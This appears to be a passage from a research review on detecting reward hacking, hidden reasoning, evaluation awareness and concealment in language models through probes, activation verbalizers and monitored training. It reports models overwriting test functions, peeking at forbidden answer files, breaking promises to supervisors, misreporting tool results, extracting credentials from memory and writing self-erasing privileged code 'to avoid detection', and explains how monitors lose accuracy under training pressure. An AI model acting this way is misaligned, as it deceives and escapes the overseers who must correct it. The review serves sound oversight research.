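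A feature found by comparing a model before and after bad training could be a cause of the misalignment or a by-product. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It also compares interventions on these directions with interventions on the same number of random directions, which is a useful check on whether the effects are specific to the persona directions.

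A persona feature and a reward-bias feature would help with different investigations. OpenAI proposes monitoring persona features during training as an early warning, and the feature could reveal that something had gone wrong even if no one knew which answers were at fault. But it wouldn't identify the flaw in the reward, and there is little reason to expect it to respond to a model that just adds chocolate to soup. In the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, the feature was most active on jailbreaks that told the model to adopt an abnormal persona, so an investigator would need to measure it on ordinary prompts before blaming a change on the model's training.

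### Testing the aim by changing the model's beliefs

All these searches depend on finding a readable feature. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a test that doesn't require one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader is any automated process that scores the model's answers.

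A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore train the model on invented documents to change its beliefs, so that seeking reward conflicts with doing what the developers intend. Marks and colleagues used the same general technique in the first stage of building their model organism. Putting the information in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

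The test uses two copies of a model. One learns from the documents that the grader prefers a certain behaviour and that another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The basic measure is

gap = R₁ − R₂

where R₁ is how often the behaviour occurs in the copy that learned that the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often it occurs in the other copy. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

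The second authority is essential because, in early experiments, Højmark and colleagues found that models taught the preference of only one authority often applied it to others. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from documents that European law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must want to follow the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model whose objective is to please users might adopt the grader's preference if it has learned no other, because it would infer that users share that preference.

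Most of the experiments used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For these, the researchers measured the gap in log-odds, ln(R/(1−R)), because a behaviour that already occurs 95% of the time has little room to increase. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% equals one from 95% to about 96.6%. They tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little.

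Another task tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time, a gap of 78 percentage points. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time in the same two conditions, a gap of 16 points.

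The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at about the same rate before it saw any of the documents, so they don't explain the 87%. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty caused the large change. This still supports the claim that the model's behaviour depended on what it thought would be rewarded, and it suggests that its honesty might not last if it came to believe the grader wanted something else.

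To validate the test, Højmark and colleagues trained three model organisms, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test correctly identified the favoured authority in all three. But on the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and note that the model they started from already leaned toward the grader. That explanation is plausible, but it leaves the test less clearly validated for users than for the other two authorities.

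The test did better on models that someone else had trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. For one coding-style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly than Kimi K2.5 had.

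The test requires permission to fine-tune the model, but not access to its activations. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 altered copies of each o3 checkpoint for the coding-style experiments alone. They had to revise the documents and training method extensively before the results were reliable, and models sometimes failed to use the new information in more complex tasks. On an unfamiliar model, a small gap could therefore mean that the documents hadn't worked, or that the reward had taught the model habits rather than a general aim. For example, a model that always recommends chocolate, whatever it believes the grader prefers, would show no gap on a test about chocolate.

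## Detecting reward hacking during generation and training

Changing a model's beliefs can show that it generally seeks reward, but not whether it cheated on a particular answer. Developers also want to catch cheating while a model is writing an answer or while training still rewards it.

Many of these cheats look trivial, such as code that skips its own tests. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that models that learn to reward-hack can become misaligned more broadly.

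### Scoring a response token by token

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor that scores every generated token for reward hacking. They first made two versions of the same model using adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instruction-following examples and the hacking adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit weaknesses in the grading of harmless tasks.

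The researchers gave both versions the same prompts and recorded the activations at each token in the last four layers. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from both versions. They then rescaled the features and used principal component analysis to compress them into a shorter list of numbers that keeps most of the variation. A separate linear classifier for each layer turned this list into a score between 0 and 1 for every token.

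The monitor averages these scores over the tokens and then over the four layers, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5. When the model writes a chain of thought, the monitor averages over only the reasoning, so it can flag the response before the model writes its final answer. Otherwise, it averages over the whole answer and can flag cheating only after it has happened. As with jailbreak probes, averaging over a long answer can hide a short cheat.

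Wilhelm and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B. They also trained adapters on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples, and kept these out of the monitor's training. They compared the monitor's predictions with GPT-4o's labels, which marked answers as hacking or honest. The table shows F1 scores for answers without a chain of thought. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is the share of hacks the monitor caught.

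| Hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking examples in all three models, although Qwen's levelled off at the higher shares.

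Llama's score started high and gradually fell during a chain of thought, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late when the adapter's training data contained few hacking examples, and was more even when it contained many. These patterns held for reasoning of roughly 64 to 512 tokens. A rule that stopped generation after a high early score might therefore work on Llama but miss most of the signal in Qwen.

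Asking for a chain of thought also raised the average score of the 5% and 10% adapters in Llama and Falcon, compared with answering directly. In Qwen the effect was weaker or reversed, and the control adapters' scores stayed low. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning can amplify an existing tendency to hack, but they stress that this evidence is only correlational.

### Hacking or the adapter?

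The classifier's labels recorded which adapter produced each token, so every token from the hacking adapter counted as hacking, even in any honest answers it gave. The two adapters also learned from different datasets, so their activations could differ because of style, subject or any other difference in the data. A classifier could therefore do very well on these labels by recognising the adapter, without detecting cheating.

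We can't tell from the mixed adapters whether the score tracks how often an adapter hacks or how closely its activations resemble those of the full hacking adapter. Training on more hacking examples probably increases both, so the score would rise in either case.

The comparison with GPT-4o is closer to what we need, but a monitor can have a high F1 without being able to tell hacks from honest answers. If GPT-4o labelled 82 of an adapter's 100 answers as hacks, a monitor that flagged all 100 would have a precision of 0.82, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.90, which is about what most of the monitors in the table scored. Wilhelm and colleagues do not report how many answers GPT-4o labelled as hacks for each adapter, or how often the monitor flagged the honest ones. The perfect scores for the control adapters are also hard to interpret, because F1 for catching hacks is undefined when there are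 no hacks and the monitor flags nothing.

Llama's high score at the start of its reasoning could mean that the model settles on a cheat early, but we would also expect a high score there if the adapter changes the activations at every token. Comparing cheating and honest answers from the same adapter would help distinguish these explanations, as would testing the monitor on an adapter trained on honest answers in the same style as the hacks.

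If the monitor mainly recognises adapters, a company that hosts models fine-tuned by its customers could still use it to look for signs of bad training data without waiting for a bad answer. But the company shouldn't use it to decide which individual answers to block.

### When the cheat is visible in the output

In a small 2026 experiment, an independent researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, to do arithmetic with a faulty grader that accepted both the correct answer and the total from reading every minus sign as a plus. The model didn't learn to exploit this on its own, so the researcher put the wrong total in the prompt as a previous attempt, added an example of copying it, and made the sums longer. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the number every time.

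A linear probe separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But comparing the answer with the number in the prompt identified every copy, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565, so it could barely predict copying in advance.

The researcher then tried to produce a better-hidden cheat by requiring the model to show several lines of working, but the model learned to do the arithmetic rather than cheat. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes produces, and this model almost never wrote plausible working that ended in the wrong total. The experiment used one tiny model and one run per setting, so it can't rule out that larger models would learn hidden cheats. It does show why a probe's high score means little until someone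 has compared it with the best available check on the output.

Internal access is more useful when checking the output is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried to reduce false factual claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT. Checking the claims with a language model and web search would have used up the training budget in three to five steps. Goodfire instead used that kind of check to label examples, trained probes on the labels, and used the probes' scores as rewards for about 360 steps. The probes read a copy of the model that stayed frozen during training.

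False claims fell by 58% when the probes also monitored the model's writing and prompted corrections. Most of this reduction came from using the probes during generation. The corrections themselves contributed about 12.5 percentage points, and their effect on the text that followed contributed 35. The other part, about 10 points, came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place.

Output checks also struggle to catch a model that reaches a correct answer by a shortcut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) reports that such reasoning is highly deceptive to monitors that read the chain of thought. The researchers instead built a detector that checks whether the model becomes confident in its answer too early. When it flags a response, they attach a note for the reward model that estimates the chance that the response doesn't match the language model's internal decision-making.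 Early confidence is not always suspicious, since a model may already know the answer to an easy question.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each of the model's weights would change a chosen score. Two answers can look similar and still have different gradients. The researchers report that their method, GRIFT, beat strong detection baselines on mathematics, coding and logic tasks. Combining it with rejection fine-tuning, in which developers discard unsuitable answers and train on the rest, improved performance on the real task once the loopholes were removed. Computing gradients takes more computation than reading activations the model has already produced, so the method is probably better suited to training data than to live conversations.

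### Flagging, screening and penalising

When an alarm goes off during training, developers can send the answer to a reviewer, leave it out of training (screening), or lower its reward (a penalty). The difference between screening and a penalty is easiest to see in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

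Suppose a coding task gives 0.5 for code that runs and 3 more for passing the tests. One answer in a group of four cheats, and the detector catches it:

| | No intervention | Screening | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Cheat | 3.5 | Left out | 0.5 |
| Honest but wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest but wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group average | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

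Without an intervention, the cheat scores 1.5 above average, so training reinforces it as much as the correct answer. Screening removes that reinforcement. The penalty puts the cheat 0.75 below average, so training makes it less likely.

Review has the least effect on what the model learns, and it suits signals that appear before any cheating. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* that a probe's score forecast when hacking would begin and how severe it would become. Removing the probe's directions from the activations reduced the hacking. With a reliable forecast, developers could pause a run and inspect the grader before the model began to exploit it.

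Training with screening or penalties also risks teaching the model to lower the detector's score without giving up the behaviour.

### Comparing a probe, a judge and the real tests

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, compares screening and penalties directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model's code replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat 0.09% of the time. After 200 steps, it cheated on about 79% of the evaluation problems. In another 14%, it replaced the test function even though its solution was correct.

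The ground-truth monitor ran the original tests and flagged answers that passed only their own version of the tests. The researchers fitted the probe to the original model's activations on labelled examples of cheating and honest code. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as an LLM judge and ran each combination three times.

| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
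| Ground truth | 100% | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe | 80% with a penalty | 0% cheating | One run learned to cheat |
| LLM judge | About 50% | Some protection, worse coding | Two runs learned to cheat, worse coding |

The judge had 50% accuracy but caught roughly 85–95% of the cheats. It also flagged many honest answers, which helps explain why the model learned less about coding. Accuracy counts missed cheats and false alarms together, although they affect training very differently.

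This may also explain why the probe prevented more cheating than a more accurate artificial monitor. The researchers made that monitor by randomly flipping some of the ground-truth labels, which left it 90% accurate. With a penalty, cheating averaged 15% under the artificial monitor and zero under the probe. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of cheating. A simpler possibility is that most of the probe's errors were false alarms, whereas random flipping makes a monitor miss about a tenth of the cheats.

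The probe's success also depended on labelled examples of this particular cheat. Developers who can already label a cheat automatically could penalise it directly, as the ground-truth monitor did, so it would be more useful to test whether a probe can stop a cheat that its builders haven't seen.

### A harder test with ten runs

Wong and colleagues ran that test in a follow-up. They trained the same model for 400 steps instead of 200, repeated every experiment ten times, and fitted the probe to data from outside the coding task. Their judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model. With an ordinary penalty from either the probe or the judge, the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

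The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than the probe and the judge, even when those two had been more accurate at the start. The artificial monitors made errors at random, so the model had no pattern to exploit.

A calculation shows why this matters. Running code earned 0.5, passing the tests earned 3 more, and the model honestly solved about 35% of problems. If a monitor has accuracy a and the penalty is 3, the expected rewards are

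cheating: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 3(1 − a)

When the monitor is 90% accurate, cheating brings a reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt brings 1.25, the same values that Wong and colleagues give. The two rewards are equal at about 82.5% accuracy. A real monitor can start above that level and fall below it as training changes the model's answers, after which cheating again brings the higher reward.

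Larger penalties did not reliably solve the problem. Small or infrequent penalties failed to stop the cheating, but stronger pressure from the monitor made the model more likely to learn to escape detection. In the most severe setting, 40% of runs deteriorated until the model gave only incorrect answers. For developers who use a probe, Wong and colleagues recommend screening out flagged answers instead of penalizing them. Screening preserved the signal that the probe detects, although the model still learned to cheat in some runs.

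*Steering RL Training* found penalties more effective than screening, but it mainly compared how well they prevented cheating, not how well they preserved the probe. Screening failed badly in one of its runs, where the probe removed more than half of the answers and the cheats it missed came to dominate the rest.

Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in only 60% of runs on an easier set of coding problems, compared with all runs on the standard set. It solved more of the easier problems honestly, so training had more such solutions to reinforce.

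The researchers then tried two tasks in which cheating is harder to define. In the first, a medical chatbot could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Lower alarm thresholds, easier questions, and either screening or a stronger judge reduced this behaviour to the level of a model trained without the flaw. In the second, the model wrote short biographies and could raise its score by inventing facts. An improved judge reduced reward hacking in this task by 86.2 percentage points, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9.

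The probe showed no advantage with biographies, even though invented facts are hard to spot in the text. It had caught 68% of cases in its own training data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during the model's training. Goodfire's probes for false claims, which had learned from labelled claims made by the same model, did much better. Access to activations seems to help only when a probe's training examples resemble the cheats it will encounter.

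### Goodfire's rewards from internal signals

In November 2026, Goodfire extended its approach to reward hacking. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and a file held the exact value, but the model was told not to open it. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

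The researchers measured how far the activations at each token lay along a direction associated with reward hacking. They took the highest value in each attempt, M, and compared it with the other attempts in the group:

s = (M − group mean) / group standard deviation

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the ordinary reward, r′ is the adjusted reward, and λ is at most 0.4. The adjustment lowers the reward for attempts that look more like cheating than the others and raises it for attempts that look less like cheating.

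Every version that used this signal nearly eliminated peeking, and the rate of honest solutions reached 96–98%. A random direction had no such effect. Leaving peeking attempts out of training worked in only one of three runs, and screening was similarly unreliable in the coding benchmark.

The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden answer file, which were not part of training. The original model opened the file in 30% of puzzles, and after ordinary Countdown training it did so in 99%. With the internal signal, the rate was at most 0.4%. However, the two tasks are quite similar, since cheating in both means opening a forbidden file.

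That cheat would also be plainly visible in a log of opened files, but the researchers do not report a version that used such a log to penalise peeking. The experiment therefore shows that an internal signal can steer training away from a cheat, but not that it does this better than an output check. The apparently honest solutions may also reflect an accidental pattern the model learned, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

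The study's experiment on sycophancy makes a better case for internal access. Earlier work had found that OLMo models became more likely to abandon an answer when a user objected after direct preference optimisation, the same training method used in the Llama replication of the biased-reward model organism. An LLM judge considered fewer than 1% of the training examples sycophantic, so filtering them out did little. Fel and colleagues instead penalised the square of

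ν = (g·v)(h·v)

where v is the sycophancy direction, h the activations, and g a measure of how quickly the model's preference between two replies changes as h changes. The model can still represent sycophancy, but training discourages it from basing its preference on it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, sycophancy stayed near its earlier level, while the model kept nearly all of the usual gains on benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

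Results were more mixed when an internal harmfulness score supplied the entire reward. In 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, scores on a test of harmful answers fell from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the models refused 14–20% of harmless prompts designed to look risky. With longer training, the models hacked this reward too, producing moralising passages or repeated refusals that still received good internal scores.

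On Countdown, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to between 87% and 90%, and to 57% in a version that let training directly alter the activations behind the score. A newly fitted probe was 97–98% accurate in every version. Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary penalty alone could make a probe unreliable, but their model, tasks and probes were different. Refitting requires new labelled examples, which developers may not have if they no longer notice the cheating.

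Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers. Fel and colleagues argue that avoiding such training wouldn't remove the risk, because developers already put indirect pressure on monitoring when they adjust rewards after seeing a hack. They also think the changes they observed are predictable enough to study and perhaps control.

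Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University who commented on a draft of the paper, told Booth that the method "could be a breakthrough". She said its practical value would depend partly on whether the improvements justify the work of identifying and interpreting the internal patterns. According to Booth, the models are roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems, and Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether probes would be as usable in systems that large.

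A developer could keep a second detector out of training to check whether the first still works, but the second may share the first's weaknesses. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers.

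## Auditing for reasoning that the model does not write down

Developers can read a model's chain of thought for signs of cheating or deception, but this works only if the model writes down the reasoning that led to its answer. If an auditor suspects that it doesn't, they have to compare the written reasoning with the model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues did this with arithmetic, where it is clear what an honest calculation would involve.

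### An honest calculation and one worked backwards

In the honest case, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph showed the model finding the square root of 64, which matched its written steps.

The other problem was to calculate 5 × cos(23423). The model can't calculate the cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In the graph, features for the user's 4 combined with features for the upcoming multiplication by 5 to give 4/5, or 0.8. The model presented 0.8 as the cosine, multiplied it by 5 and arrived at the user's answer. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.76, so someone who checked this step might have taken 0.8 for ordinary rounding.

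When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", the response moved away from 0.8. They then changed the user's suggested answer in both problems. In the cosine problem, the written steps consistently ended at the user's suggestion. In the square-root problem, the model always found that the root of 64 is 8 and gave the correct answer, though it wavered somewhat along the way.

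Anyone who can edit a prompt can try different hints without access to activations. The graph also shows how the hint reached the answer. But the researchers already suspected the hint, so the example doesn't show that they would have noticed an influence they hadn't thought of. The graph also doesn't explain why the model used the hint, because it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the model's computation on a cosine problem without a hint. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. They think the model was guessing, but they can't rule out a crude estimate in the part of the computation that the graph missed.

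### Leaving something out and making something up

Researchers also commonly use hints to test written reasoning without looking inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic added hints to evaluation questions for two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and checked whether the models mentioned using them. Anthropic described the results as negative for anyone hoping to rely on the chain of thought.

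*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test because a transformer does many things in parallel, so any short written account has to leave some out. An unmentioned hint therefore doesn't show that the rest of the account is false. This is a fair objection to counting omissions, but it doesn't apply to the cosine answer, where the model presented a calculation that it had not done.

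*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports evidence from probes that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. The reasoning may still be correct, just as someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 can give a correct proof of it. But an auditor cannot assume that the stated reasons played any part in the choice.

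### Turning activations into text

Probes and labelled features suit auditors who know which concept they are looking for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that auditors can use without choosing a concept in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a single activation list h from a middle or late layer and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the activation reconstructor, estimates h from those paragraphs alone.

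The reconstructor is there because, as Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can grade the description directly. Researchers can measure how close the rebuilt list ĥ comes to the original:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

They report this as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / L₀

where L₀ is the error from guessing the average activation every time. If L₀ is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

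Untrained copies produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these descriptions, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that allowed a close reconstruction, while the reconstructor learned to make better use of them. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from straying from readable language.

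### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

The error L does not reward a description for being true. Suppose h comes from a passage about Korean royal records, and the description correctly names the dynasty but adds a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Because the chronicle belongs to the same subject, adding it may do little harm to the reconstruction and could even improve it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an error of this kind. Their NLAs made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even though the reconstructions improved.

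They also deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured the reconstruction again. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for single transcripts were too noisy to verify a particular claim.

Two networks trained together might also develop a private code, in which the useful information lies in word order or odd phrasing. To check, the researchers shuffled the paragraphs, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

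The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can add plausible guesses to its descriptions, and this problem is harder to test for. If an activation encodes "exam question", the verbalizer might add that someone is grading the answer, because exams usually involve grading. A linear probe is much less able to add such details. Training could also encourage guesses, because it started with examples that were another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

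Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. Both habits worked when they checked claims about the input text. They couldn't run the same check on claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

Interventions provide some evidence there. The researchers can edit a description, rebuild activations from both versions, and steer the model with the difference:

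Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

The researchers tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a system prompt that promised a reward for even numbers and a user who asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description at one token, and steering with the resulting Δ, made odd answers more common. Steering in a random direction had less effect. The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so it probably changed something the choice depended on. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

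### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Developers mostly detect it from what the model writes. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. An NLA description from the same transcript read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

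To measure test awareness more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues verbalized the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A language model then checked the descriptions for signs that the model recognised a test, not just mentions of the task's format. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions contained such signs.

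By this measure, awareness of being tested exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Stated awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail evaluation. Among 50 transcripts of real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the method flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

The 5% threshold is close to the measure's noise level. Two out of 50 is 4%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Small error rates also add up, because a transcript is counted if the description of any of its 50 tokens is flagged. If the check wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 5% of transcripts that showed no real awareness. A rate just above 5% is therefore weak evidence of awareness by itself.

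The better evidence comes from changing how much a situation looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several differences were within the noise. The measure also rose when they steered the model toward a separate direction for test awareness and fell when they steered away from it. These results suggest that the measure tracks something real, but it works best for comparisons, since a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model sees a 20% chance that it is being tested.

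The method can also miss awareness of being tested when the model writes it down. In the blackmail evaluation, it found less awareness than the model's text contained, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. The descriptions did not express this awareness even next to the passage where the model mentioned a test.

Asking the model afterwards whether it was being tested would take fewer resources, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question might prompt the model to work this out for the first time, and that a deceptive model might lie. They expect the verbalizer to be less vulnerable to both problems because it receives one activation and not the conversation, but they call this speculation.

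### Words a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, another way to read unwritten reasoning. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change to each input would change each output. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize" by measuring an activation's average effect on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts.

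The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

This is promising for audits because deliberate reasoning about deceiving someone might pass through the J-space even if the model never wrote it down. But Anthropic also finds that most of what a model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. A harmful habit, like the biased-reward model's direct association of soup with chocolate, might not appear there.

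### How Anthropic's audits proceed

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing its capabilities and safety tests. In its 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic inhibited the model's representations of being tested to see whether it behaved worse. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 added an early form of the activation verbalizer.

One finding from that audit shows how one tool can suggest an explanation and another can help check it. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code-execution tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the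 problem. Descriptions of deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

The verbalizer can also point auditors to the cause of a behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that, well before switching, the model had wrongly inferred that the user was a native speaker of that language. Anthropic then searched for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

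Using an NLA to read the activation at every token would take too much compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens would need about 5 million tokens of description. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners for cyber defence, describes a first step that takes less compute.

Anthropic chose sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. It regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation exceeded the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature had activated for a harmless reason, such as a story about a deceptive character.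 Staff reviewed the most worrying groups by hand.

The grouping is essential because the threshold is loose. If an audit used 50 features with independent errors, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the 99th percentile on at least one feature. The grouping also means that Claude's output determines much of what the human reviewers see.

For the cases that remain, Anthropic reads the active features at each token, translates selected activations into text, and steers the model to test whether a representation affects its behaviour. It also checks the explanation against behaviour, for example by cutting a transcript just before a harmful action and generating many new continuations. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that this monitoring revealed, but never used the features directly as a training signal, which avoids one way of teaching a model to evade them. It followed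 the same procedure in the later card for Claude Opus 4.7.

### When steering both ways stops the behaviour

In one Claude Code session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user insisted, the model searched the computer for credentials and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search.

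Strengthening that feature reduced the search for credentials because the model more often refused, calling the task unsafe. Weakening it also reduced the search, because the model no longer considered looking in memory and used ordinary means instead. An auditor who had only weakened the feature would have concluded that it caused the misbehaviour, while one who had only strengthened it would have concluded that it was a safeguard. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it.

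Steering an earlier version of the model along the "peaceful" or "relaxed" emotion directions made destructive actions more common and reduced deliberation, while steering it toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. So an auditor can't assume that a feature with a pleasant label indicates safe behavior.

### Concealment in Mythos Preview

Anthropic found a few cases in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and hid the violation. Its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none for the final version.

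In one case, the model needed to edit files it did not have permission to edit. It inserted code into a configuration file that would run with higher privileges and then erase itself. The model wrote that erasing the code would keep later file comparisons clean, which is technically plausible. Features for strategic manipulation and concealed actions were active as it wrote and ran the code, and the verbalizer's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

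The internal evidence makes the innocent explanation less likely, but self-erasing code resembles malware, and a concealment feature might activate because of that resemblance alone. Running the model on harmless scripts that delete their own temporary files would show how much of the activation comes from the form of the code.

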